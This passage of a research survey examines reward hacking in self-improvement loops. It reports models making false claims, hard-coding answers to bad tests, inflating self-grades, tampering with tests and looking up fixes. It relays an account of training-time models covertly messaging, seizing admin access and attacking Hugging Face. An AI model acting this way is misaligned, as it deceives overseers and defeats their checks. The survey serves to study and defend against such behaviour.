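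Given a single try at the harder version of this task, GPT-4o-mini never made the false claim in 10,240 trials. GPT-4o made it in 0.2% of trials and o1-mini in 1.1%. When the models could see their rewards and reflect, GPT-4o-mini made the claim in 2% of runs, and the other models' rates rose as high as 97%. Extra attempts alone don't explain the increase, because even at o1-mini's single-try rate, ten independent attempts would include a false claim only about 10% of the time. The models were using the low scores to work out what would score higher.

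The task offers no honest way to earn a high reward, and a run ends as soon as the reward is high, so a model that keeps trying can succeed only by gaming. These numbers therefore measure how readily a model finds the dishonest route when no other route earns a high reward. They are weak evidence of how often it would take that route if honest work earned one too. McKee-Reid and colleagues also note that in many cases the model tried to complete the missing items without plotting anything, despite instructions that it was too late. Reflection never led a model to the most extreme option they tested, rewriting the code that computes its reward.

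Still, a model that reports honestly and receives −1 can't tell from the number whether its report was mistaken or the scorer was.

### What newer models do

All the models in these three experiments are at least two years old. Nobody appears to have repeated the essay experiment with human graders on newer models, so it is not known whether the gap between the model judge and human readers has closed. The tweet reruns are recent but use models from 2024 or earlier.

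In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models, including GPT-5, rate their own work more leniently in the conversation that produced it. In a test on code patches, ratings given in a fresh conversation ranked a working patch above a failing one 99% of the time. This dropped to 92% when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. The models were lenient mainly toward patches that didn't work. Neither telling a model that it had written the patch nor giving it more room to reason made much difference.

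These were single ratings, so they don't show how leniency builds up over several rounds. They support giving the judge a fresh context, but they don't explain why unequal histories closed the gap in the essay experiment, because the judge there could still see earlier rounds.

Using a different model as judge may not be enough either. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that judges from other model families also accepted wrong answers from a model trained on its own grades. A strict panel of judges from three families still accepted 55% of them.

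The most direct test of newer models in a full loop comes from coding. *Bridging Online and Offline RL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces COBALT, a method for training models that write a program, see one test that it fails, and revise it. The experiment examines what a reviser does when the feedback is wrong, a question that applies whether the feedback comes from tests, as it does here, or from a model's opinion.

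To find out, Chen and colleagues swapped the expected outputs of two of the visible tests for each problem. For the program that adds up the numbers from 1 to N, the corrupted tests would expect 500,500 for N = 10 and 55 for N = 1,000. A correct program fails only the two corrupted tests, so every failure reported for it is false. Uncorrupted hidden tests measured whether the programs worked.

| Model | Correct at first | After one revision | After eight revisions |
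|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4% | 71.4% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9% | 60.5% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7% | 34.3% | 34.7% |
| R1-Distill 8B | 30.2% | 25.5% | 25.0% |

All four models changed correct programs to pass a false test. GPT-5's results alternately improved and worsened between rounds because it followed the latest test it had seen and undid the damage when a sound test failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results kept getting worse, although they improved steadily when the tests were right.

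In most of the models, the most common change was what Chen and colleagues call semantic drift, in which the model concluded that it had misunderstood the problem and solved a different one. This accounted for 40% to 70% of cases. Models also commonly changed the program's general logic to fit the bad test. Hard-coding the answer the test required was rarer in most models. In one example, a test for a prime-checking program wrongly counted 0 as prime, and the model added a line returning "True" for 0, with a comment explaining that the feedback required it.

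Whether this is reward hacking in the same sense as the false checklist is debatable. A programmer who trusted the tests might make the same change, and the comment about 0 hid nothing. But the problem statement given to the model defined a prime number. The experiment shows that these models often follow feedback over the task as written. This is useful when the tests are sound, but it lets a faulty judge's mistakes into the finished work.

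Training affects how often this happens. After reinforcement learning on correct tests, including COBALT, the number of such changes rose from 229 to 855 for Qwen3 8B and from 61 to 196 for R1-Distill 8B. Adding examples with corrupted tests to the training reduced the counts to 85 and 119. The Qwen model trained this way improved under false feedback, from 47.7% correct to 50.5% after eight revisions, while the version trained without those examples fell from 47.0% to 41.4%. A model can evidently learn to keep a correct answer despite false feedback. However, the training and evaluation used the same kind of corruption, so it is unclear whether the training also helps with other faults, such as a judge that prefers wordy essays.

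### When the text is a prompt

When a loop revises a prompt, an exploit carries over into later answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a system that identifies defects and gives reasons for its findings. A model judges whether those reasons match the expected ones. One revision of the system's prompt raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same.

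*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) explains that the judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, so the reviser changed the prompt to wrap every explanation in a fixed preamble full of them. It did this without breaking any rule or touching any forbidden file. After tuning on 15 directories of code, the judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but on the full set of 54 repositories it agreed only 51.9% of the time.

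One advantage of prompts over weights is that people can read them. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran the GEPA prompt reviser on tasks with exploitable rewards and found that the resulting prompts described the exploits in plain language. Deleting those passages before using the prompt reduced the unwanted behaviour and kept the legitimate gains. This works only if someone reads the prompt and recognises the exploit. Wahi cautions that even a readable change can be hard to assess, because one added line may change a model's behaviour a lot while a long addition may do almost nothing.

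## Loops that revise programs

It took 23 human graders to find out whether the college essays had improved, but researchers can check a program by running more tests. The reviser works with a public set of tests, and the researchers then score the program on a private, held-out set. If only the public score has gone up, the loop hasn't improved the program in any way the private tests can detect.

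### A hundred steps of optimisation

In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (ICLR, 2026), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 in the same 100-step loop. At each step, the model edited a program, ran the public evaluation and continued from a promising version.

The loop worked on 43 KernelBench tasks, where the goal is to write a faster GPU kernel, a small program that carries out one step of a neural network's computation on a graphics processor. The public score is the kernel's speed-up when run by itself. For the private score, the researchers put the kernel into a full model and measured how fast the model trained. In ten more tasks, from ALE-Bench, the goal is to write methods for solving problems such as scheduling and packing. The public score for these tasks uses a limited set of problem instances, and the private score uses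 the full set.

The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the public score improved and the private score did not. By this definition, 73.8% of KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of ALE-Bench optimisations were hacks. These figures combine five versions of the loop, four of which included a self-critique step. Without that step, the KernelBench rates were 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex, 81.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.1-Codex hacked least often, but its public gains exceeded its real ones by the widest margin.

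The problem also grew as the loop ran. The share of KernelBench tasks with a public gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. Zhao and colleagues describe these differences as rates of hacking in the abstract. They suggest that the loop finds most of the legitimate improvements in its early steps, so it increasingly finds exploits in later ones.

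The numbers fit that explanation but don't establish it. A task can't count as hacked until the loop has found a public gain, and a longer search has more chances to find one. If two in three public gains brought no faster training at every stage, and the share of tasks with a public gain rose from 40% to 87%, the difference would grow from 27 points to 58. That is almost exactly how much it grew, and it could happen without the loop becoming any more prone to hacking. Either way, the longer search left more tasks with a better public score and no faster training.

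Separate evidence suggests that one hack can lead to more. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied teams of agents that could read each other's submissions. When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any submissions to read. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". The study used separate agents rather than one reviser working on its own program, but many revision loops also show the reviser earlier attempts. A gate that rejects a hack may therefore do little to prevent more hacks if the rejected program stays in the history.

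### Asking the model to check itself

The other four versions of the loop added what Zhao and colleagues call retrospection. At certain steps, the model reviews the history of the search, including the code changes and their scores, and judges whether it has been exploiting quirks of the benchmark. If it judges that it has, the loop adds its criticism to later prompts. Three versions ran this review at random, with a 10%, 15% or 20% chance after each step. The fourth ran it whenever the public score reached a new best.

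| When the model reviews the search | Hacking rate, KernelBench | Hacking rate, ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Two versions reduced hacking on KernelBench, by 17 and 19 points. Each KernelBench figure covers 387 runs (43 tasks, three models and three trials of each), so a 17-point drop is larger than chance would usually produce. But it is hard to see why reviewing 15% of steps should help when reviewing 10% or 20% does not, and such a narrow working range makes the setting unreliable.

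Reviewing each new best score raised the hacking rate on ALE-Bench by 21 points, although it makes more sense to review then, when a new hack would first be rewarded. Even that increase is uncertain, because there were only ten tasks and the margin of error on a single model's rate was as high as 19 points.

Retrospection is a weak form of violation feedback. It adds no tests, does not change the score and cannot reject a program. The model looking for the hack is also the one that wrote it. Rereading the code might reveal an obvious trick, such as a kernel that gains speed by disabling the calculations a model needs to learn, but a scheduling method that overfits the public instances may look ordinary.

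### Hacking or overfitting?

Many people wouldn't call that scheduling method cheating. Zhao and colleagues themselves equate reward hacking on ALE-Bench with overfitting, in which a program improves on the examples used to tune it but not on others. A conscientious programmer who tried a hundred variations on a few examples and kept the best could easily make the same mistake.

The KernelBench measure has a different weakness, in that it may miss a real but small improvement. Suppose a kernel accounts for 2% of training time and the reviser makes it twice as fast without cheating. Training then speeds up by about 1%, which ordinary variation in timings could hide. If the measured training speed did not increase, the study would count the real improvement as a hack.

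The 73.8% figure also includes kernels that fail when the researchers use them in training. Some of these may be exploits, such as a kernel that works only for the input sizes in the public test. But a kernel that can't support training could still suit a company that only wants to run a finished model, so whether it is a hack depends on the purpose stated in the task. The figure is best read as the share of optimisations whose gains on the public test didn't carry over, and it probably overstates how often the models exploited the test.

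One way to tell reward hacking from overfitting is to ask whether the model knew that its method defeated the purpose of the task, since overfitting requires no such knowledge. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring code to get impossibly high scores. The models disavowed such strategies when METR asked about them.

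Overfitting to the tests and copying a published fix both count as reward hacking in the broad sense, and both can leave a company with a program that fails on new inputs, but they need different remedies. Fresh or more varied tests reduce overfitting but do little about an agent that copies a published fix, because the copy may pass every test. In Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld's *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of reward hacking on programming problems, a model judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous hacks, and held-out tests improved detection very little.

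### Building whole systems

A gap between public and private scores is easier to interpret if the private tests require nothing new, so Zhao and colleagues designed SpecBench that way. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, about 1,500 lines long in the reference version, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent receives a written specification and public tests, most of which check one feature at a time. The private tests combine those features.

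For a database, for example, the visible tests separately check whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test may require all three in one query. The specification covers these combinations, and the reference program passes both sets of tests. If $s_{\text{val}}$ and $s_{\text{test}}$ are the shares of visible and held-out tests that a program $c$ passes, the reward hacking gap is

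$$\Delta(c) = s_{\text{val}}(c) - s_{\text{test}}(c).$$

Over about 2,000 runs, most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had a gap of 43 to 48 points between visible and held-out scores, however the loop chose which version to revise. No selection rule was best for every agent. Codex had its largest gap when the loop kept the best version in a single chain, and OpenCode, an open-source agent, had its largest when the loop branched from the most promising version. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap, and the largest gaps often grew.

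The worst gaps were also larger on longer programs. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference program has fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks where it has more than 25,000. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this trend to the growing number of ways features can interact. Sparser testing may also explain part of it. The long tasks average 54 visible tests and the short ones 53, but the long programs are about nine times as large, so each test has to check much more code. A company that added tests as its program grew might see a weaker trend.

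Less capable models had larger gaps, as one would expect if the gap mostly measures unfinished or faulty work. When Zhao and colleagues read a selection of the programs, they found few deliberate exploits like Codex's table of compiler outputs. Far more often, an agent had written each feature separately without making the features work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from joining two tables. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate reward hacking.

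The C compiler that Claude wrote under human supervision gives some idea of how large the gap can be without any tuning on SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests, which its developers never used, and 83.3% of the held-out tests, a gap of 14.5 points. Half of the held-out tests came from the suite its developers had used, so the compiler would probably do worse on completely new tests. Agents building a compiler with the branching search had a median gap of 55 points, most of which needs another explanation.

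The obvious remedy is to show the agent better tests. Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, some of them about as hard as the held-out tests. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, a drop equivalent to about three of the eleven held-out tests. On the C compiler task it grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. More tests seem to help when the agent can do the work but the old tests didn't require it. On the database task, better tests removed most of the gap without a separate violation signal.

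### How often current models cheat

Most of the models in these two studies date from late 2025 or early 2026. Two tests cover newer models, but they measure how often an agent takes an opportunity to cheat rather than comparing public and private scores.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat in ten kinds of task. In one, an agent must use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken, but the image's metadata points to a file containing the coordinates. Noticing the pointer is allowed, but trying to read the file counts as cheating. In September 2026, average cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7.

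Cheating rates varied widely between tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to use a planted proof in 62% of the maths tasks but never cheated in five of the other categories. GPT-6 Sol cheated 72% of the time overall but never in software engineering, where the agent repairs a program as a test for a job interview and could look up the existing repair.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, gives much lower rates for the newest models. Averaged over 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the failures, in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a large file that another team was still using.

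The two tests can also be compared on the same models, using Gray Swan results from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | CheatBench, all tasks | CheatBench, software engineering | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 5% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 15% | 50.9% |

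Claude Opus 5.5 cheated far less often than the other two models in both tests. But a reasonable estimate of how often Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat while repairing a program could be 5% or 63%, depending on the result used.

This is partly because several CheatBench tasks cannot be passed honestly. In a jigsaw-counting task the checker rejects the correct count, and in a writing task it accepts only a near copy of another candidate's text. The agent doesn't know this, so these tasks measure what it does after honest work has repeatedly failed. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) also suggests that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck.

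Small changes in the set-up also affect how often models cheat. Phan and colleagues reran someone else's chess test, which asked the agent to beat the best chess programs in the world. When they changed one sentence to call the opponents "other players", the share of games in which GPT-6 Astra consulted a chess engine it could access fell from 90% to 15%. Explicit instructions not to cheat also lower the rates of most models. Swapping the provider's own harness for a general one raised Muse Spark 1.3's rate from 42% to 97%.

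Measured cheating rates also depend on what counts as cheating. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, counts actions that go outside a task's stated scope or break an explicit rule, while CheatBench often relies on expectations that a sensible person would infer. The choice of denominator can matter as much. Kouremetis's *Every Model Cheats* (2026) audited 22 models on hacking challenges and found that 37.1% of passes involved cheating. But the models passed only 41.5% of the time, so cheated passes made up about 15% of all runs.

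Results also differ on whether better models cheat less. SpecBench found smaller gaps in stronger models, whereas Phan and colleagues found that the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than newer models. Both findings can be true because a stronger model writes a more complete program, which narrows SpecBench's gap, but is also better at finding the planted file.

A very capable model may also recognise that a planted shortcut is a test. In quick experiments that peralice (2026) calls tentative, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Claude Fable 5.2 ignored nearly all planted shortcuts in most environments. In one environment where it did cheat, its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt began by saying that this was a test of agent behaviour. On an ordinary task, making a program faster, with a flawed scorer and nothing planted, it did an unusual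 amount of work outside the timed function and tailored its code to the evaluation data. A low cheating rate on planted shortcuts is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in a loop whose score has a loophole nobody noticed.

Neither CheatBench nor Gray Swan's test follows a long revision loop. A CheatBench agent may check its work many times, but it works on one task, often for an hour or less, and no later run builds on the result. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) comes a little closer by chaining tasks to imitate longer work, and found reward hacking rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. AIDE² went through 99 rewrites. Gray Swan found a cheating rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If each of 100 revisions had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance of at least one cheat would be 55%. In a real loop the revisions aren't independent, and Vaid's results suggest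 that after the first cheat the next one becomes much more likely.

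## Loops that retrain the model

Comparing more proposals doesn't make the reviser itself any more likely to cheat, but retraining it on its rewarded attempts can.

In the simplest kind of retraining, a model attempts many tasks, the system keeps the attempts that earn the visible reward, and the model learns to imitate them. Suppose 1% of attempts cheat, every cheat passes, and half of the honest attempts pass. Cheats then make up about 2% of what the system keeps, and a model that imitates this material exactly will cheat on 2% of its next attempts. In general, if a share $c$ of attempts cheat and a share $h$ of honest attempts pass, the share that cheat after one round is

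$$c' = \frac{c}{c + (1-c)h}.$$

Each round multiplies the odds of cheating, $c/(1-c)$, by $1/h$. With $h = 0.5$, the odds double each round, so cheats make up 56% of attempts after seven rounds and 91% after ten.

Cheats would stay at 1% of attempts if honest attempts always passed, but would make up half after two rounds if only one in ten honest attempts passed. The risk is therefore greatest on tasks the model can't yet do, though it shrinks if training makes honest attempts more successful. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities by a different formula, but it also favours attempts that score above average.

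A habit in the weights is also harder to delete than an exploit in a program or a prompt, and it may affect any later task.

### A model that marks its own work

Cheating is easiest when the model sets its own reward. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested this with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. (Wireheading means taking control of the measurement that produces a reward. The name comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves instead of seeking food.)

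The models did single-digit arithmetic, classified film reviews as positive or negative, and summarised news articles in one sentence. ROUGE, an automatic measure, scored each summary by how much its wording overlapped with a reference summary. In the control arm, outside scores like this one set the reward. In the "honest" arm, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the "selfgrade" arm, the model's grade was the reward.

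Africa and Ting prove when inflating the grade wins. Suppose the model can always award itself a 1, while honest grading earns at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ on average because the work is imperfect. Let $\gamma$, a number below 1, discount later rewards. Awarding full marks at every step earns

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

which is the most the model could possibly earn. One honest step followed by full marks ever after earns at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is lower by at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$. Inflation therefore pays whenever honest work falls short of perfect.

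The proof shows that a model earns more by inflating its grade than by grading honestly, which doesn't strictly mean that it will do the task badly. It could write a good summary and then give itself full marks, but it would earn no more than by giving full marks to a bad one.

The experiment's results fit the theory. On summaries, Llama's accuracy and reward were both about 0.20 in the control arm. In the selfgrade arm, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed around 0.05. Grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 in the selfgrade arm and by about 0.55 in the honest arm. Africa and Ting describe the 0.55 as overconfidence, although a good summary can score low on ROUGE by using different words from the reference. The difference between the two arms is better evidence, because the models graded themselves in both.

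Inflation on the film reviews was only about 0.20 in the selfgrade arm. Africa and Ting think ambiguous tasks such as summarising make inflation more attractive, but easier tasks also leave less room for it. A model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can't inflate its grades by more than 0.20, since no grade can exceed 1.

Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. The more likely explanation is that it kept an ability it already had, since a correct sum added nothing to the reward in this arm. Africa and Ting suggest instead that capable models may treat good work and inflated grades as two sources of reward.

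Using an outside score removed most of the inflation and left almost none on arithmetic and film reviews. This kind of loop mainly needs a different scorer, and a separate signal for constraint violations would add little.

### When the reward itself collapses

Retraining can also lower the visible reward. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on competitive-programming problems and rewarded each program that an automatic grader accepted. In one 200-step run, the larger model's pass rate rose from 25% to 81% within about 50 steps and then fell almost to zero.

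Lin also ran chains of ten 20-step rounds, each starting from the model the previous round had produced. Over five chains, the larger model finished with an average pass rate of 11.8%, and the smaller one with 4.9%. Two changes helped the larger model:

- Lin stopped each round three steps after the point where the previous one had peaked, and carried the best saved copy of the weights forward. The average was then 22.2%, over three chains.
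- Lin switched to GRPO, a training method that compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same problem. The average was then 20.7%.

In a separate test with longer rounds, penalising the model for drifting from a reference copy did not prevent the drops.

Lin thinks that continued training narrows the model around brittle patterns and overwrites its knowledge of programming. But the scores are so erratic that the collapse is hard to measure. In the test with longer rounds, the unpenalised model ended its first round at 6% and started the next at 63%, supposedly with the same weights. In another test, Lin continued training from a copy saved at the peak and another saved after the collapse. Twenty steps later they scored 81% and 0%, but their averages over those twenty steps were 27% and 24%. The score at any one step may depend heavily on which problems come up.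 The 200-step run also used only one random seed.

Even if the collapse is real, it isn't reward hacking, because the reward falls along with the model's ability. Anyone monitoring the reward would notice the drop and could restore an earlier copy of the weights.

A reward that stays high is harder to interpret. Lin cites earlier work on models rewarded for agreement among their own answers. These models learned to ignore the question and give the same templated answer each time, which would produce perfect agreement.

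### Blocking one way to cheat

Coding agents can earn a high reward by looking up answers. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes training an agent to repair bugs from real software projects. The original fixes are public, so the team removed the parts of each project's history that could reveal them. Later in training, the agent learned other ways to retrieve the same information online.

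The agent needed the internet for legitimate work such as installing packages, so the team could not disconnect it. Instead, the team checked each command, blocked any that combined a link to a code repository with a network tool, and told the agent what was prohibited. When team members read through the agent's work, they found that the block had effectively eliminated the hacking. The average number of steps the agent took per task also rose from 50 to 130. The team saw this as a new ability to handle long tasks, and an increase is what one would expect of an agent that had to find the fix itself.

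*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a follow-up from the same team, measures the effect on scores, but with a different model and a penalty instead of a block. A monitor reviewed everything the agent did during training and reduced the reward for suspicious steps. The results below are averages over three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. The first row is the sum of the other two.

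| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed with no flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |

The separate record of shortcuts shows that the monitor improved the agent, although the pass rate alone, which was almost eight points lower, would suggest the opposite. This is the clearest evidence so far for keeping a violation signal separate from the visible reward, because the tests alone could not distinguish passes that used shortcuts from passes that didn't.

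But the true gain is probably smaller than 20 points. The unmonitored agent may have looked up fixes for some bugs it could have repaired honestly, and the clean score counts all of those as failures. The clean score also counts any shortcut the monitor missed as a success, and the monitored agent had trained against that kind of detection. The team tried to catch new shortcuts by having a reviewer look for them after each stretch of training.

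*The Verification Horizon* also compares the pass rates of runs that used different shortcuts, after the team had removed the easiest leaks. Runs that retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time and runs that tampered with the tests passed 47% of the time, compared with 60% for all runs. Agents may resort to tampering on problems that are already going badly, so these figures don't measure how much each shortcut helped. They do suggest that training was more likely to strengthen retrieval than tampering.

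*Maco-RL* (2026) describes similar behaviour in agents that copied existing solutions during early training. Its developers then removed the copies from the training environments and restored protected test files so that edits to them could not affect the final score. These fixes need no monitor, but they cover only the leaks that someone has found.

### From one model to the next

A habit can also outlast the model that learned it. In the best-documented case, a harmless one, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. Mentions of these creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4.

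OpenAI traced the goblin mentions to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in ChatGPT's other responses. OpenAI had trained the model with a reward meant to encourage Nerdy's playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets, this reward tended to favour answers that mentioned a goblin or gremlin over answers to the same problems that didn't.

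The reward applied only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without that personality as with it. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred, and describes how it could then reach a new model if the trained model's answers containing goblins become training examples.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and removing a bad reward doesn't change the examples it has already shaped. Although GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to its coding agent, Codex.

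No drop in test scores revealed the habit of mentioning goblins, but once people noticed it, the word was easy to search for. A habit without a distinctive word would be harder to trace. OpenAI also found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons in the training data for GPT-5.5, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) followed a more serious behavior, reward hacking, from a teacher model to its students. The task is to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 20 can make 35 as 20 + 3 × 5. The model writes its answer in one file, and a second file tests it. The model can edit both files, so it can also pass the test by changing the target or by rewriting the test to accept anything.

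The team collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, a common way to ensure quality. About 1.2% of those had passed by cheating, which o4-mini sometimes did when it couldn't find an answer. The filter couldn't remove these solutions because it checked only whether they passed the test.

Without these examples, six of eight student models improved at the game during reinforcement learning and did not learn to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues then trained those six on the few bad examples first. The models still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, ended up cheating more than 96% of the time. Three of the other four were smaller or slower learners, which might explain the difference, but Llama-3.1-8B is about as large as the two that cheated and stayed near zero throughout.

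The examples also seem to have taught a particular way to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B cheated almost entirely by rewriting the test, while a smaller model that learned to cheat without the examples changed the target number.

Some of the cheating carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% in the original model to 38% after both stages of training. The model cheated in yet another way, by copying expected answers from the visible tests. A small AI judge identified these cheats, and it agreed only moderately to substantially with human reviewers. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but judge errors are unlikely to explain the whole increase.

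### From cheating to other misconduct

Copying test answers and rewriting a test are similar kinds of cheating, but learning to reward hack can also lead to very different misconduct. Rogero summarises a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models that learned to reward hack became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Khalifa and colleagues add that these were Claude models that had learned to hack coding benchmarks, and that they also cooperated with malicious users in unrelated settings.

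If that result holds generally, rewarding a violation does harm well beyond the violation itself, and designers have reason to act on even trivial cheating before the model trains on it. Further training on human feedback removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested the model only in conversation might think the problem was solved.

A more successful remedy was inoculation prompting, in which the model is told during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model then learns to hack while following instructions, which may be why it doesn't disobey them elsewhere. Rogero notes, however, that nobody understands the effect well. The method has gaps, and MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend it only alongside other defences.

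Khalifa and colleagues compared several remedies on the number game, using the Qwen model that had cheated most. Inoculation prompting nearly eliminated cheating once they removed the permission to cheat, but the model's honest results fell early in training and only partly recovered. Prompts that forbade tampering also reduced cheating, but the stricter version reduced correct answers to zero. Removing the cheats from the teacher's examples worked best, keeping cheating near zero while the model solved about 78% of the games. Penalising detected cheats during training also preserved honest performance. The comparison measured only cheating and correct answers, so it doesn't show which remedy best prevents wider misconduct.

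Closing a loophole after training has rewarded its use may not stop a model from looking for others. Rogero describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system during training for more than two months in 2026, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI discovered this when the system crashed in early July. It revoked the access, patched the vulnerabilities and continued training. Days later the models found a new way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks. Rogero argues that training had reinforced the search for exploits. The sequence fits that explanation, but there is no comparison with models that had never succeeded at an exploit.

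Teaching a model good rules beforehand doesn't reliably protect it either. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on a written constitution that included a rule never to game an evaluation. They then rewarded it in coding environments that it could hack. In a version without the constitution, this reward training raised cheating from 3% to 38% on new coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions. The versions trained on the constitution also learned to cheat on these tasks. The rules had some lasting effect, since those versions cheated less on short writing tasks.

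Khursheed and colleagues also tried continuing to reward the model for following the constitution during the coding training. This did not reduce the cheating, probably because hacking a coding task still earned full reward.

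## Penalties, adaptive multipliers and gates

To discourage cheating, designers have to reduce the reward for it or stop the loop from keeping it. They can subtract a fixed penalty, adjust the penalty as violations occur, compare revisions first by violations and then by reward, or reject every revision that violates a constraint.

### From a limit to a price

Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the average reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J_C(\pi)$ its average violation cost. In the simplest case an attempt costs 1 if it breaks the constraint and 0 if it doesn't, so the average cost is the violation rate. Designers who will tolerate an average cost of at most $d$ want to solve

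$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

Most learning algorithms maximise a single number, so researchers usually turn the limit into a price. They introduce a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ and write

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d).$$

Suppose an opponent chooses $\lambda$ to minimize $L$. If the policy stays within the limit, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which leaves $J_R$. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can lower $L$ without bound by raising $\lambda$. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest $J_R$ among those within the limit.

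For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so maximising $L$ amounts to scoring each attempt as

$$\text{reward} - \lambda \times \text{cost}.$$

The multiplier is the amount of reward that one unit of violation forfeits. Designers who don't know what it should be can adjust it the way the opponent would. When the cost is above $d$, raising $\lambda$ lowers $L$, and when the cost is below $d$, reducing $\lambda$ does. This gives the update

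$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\text{cost} - d)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of each step. The maximum stops $\lambda$ from becoming negative, which would reward violations.

### The four methods on one example

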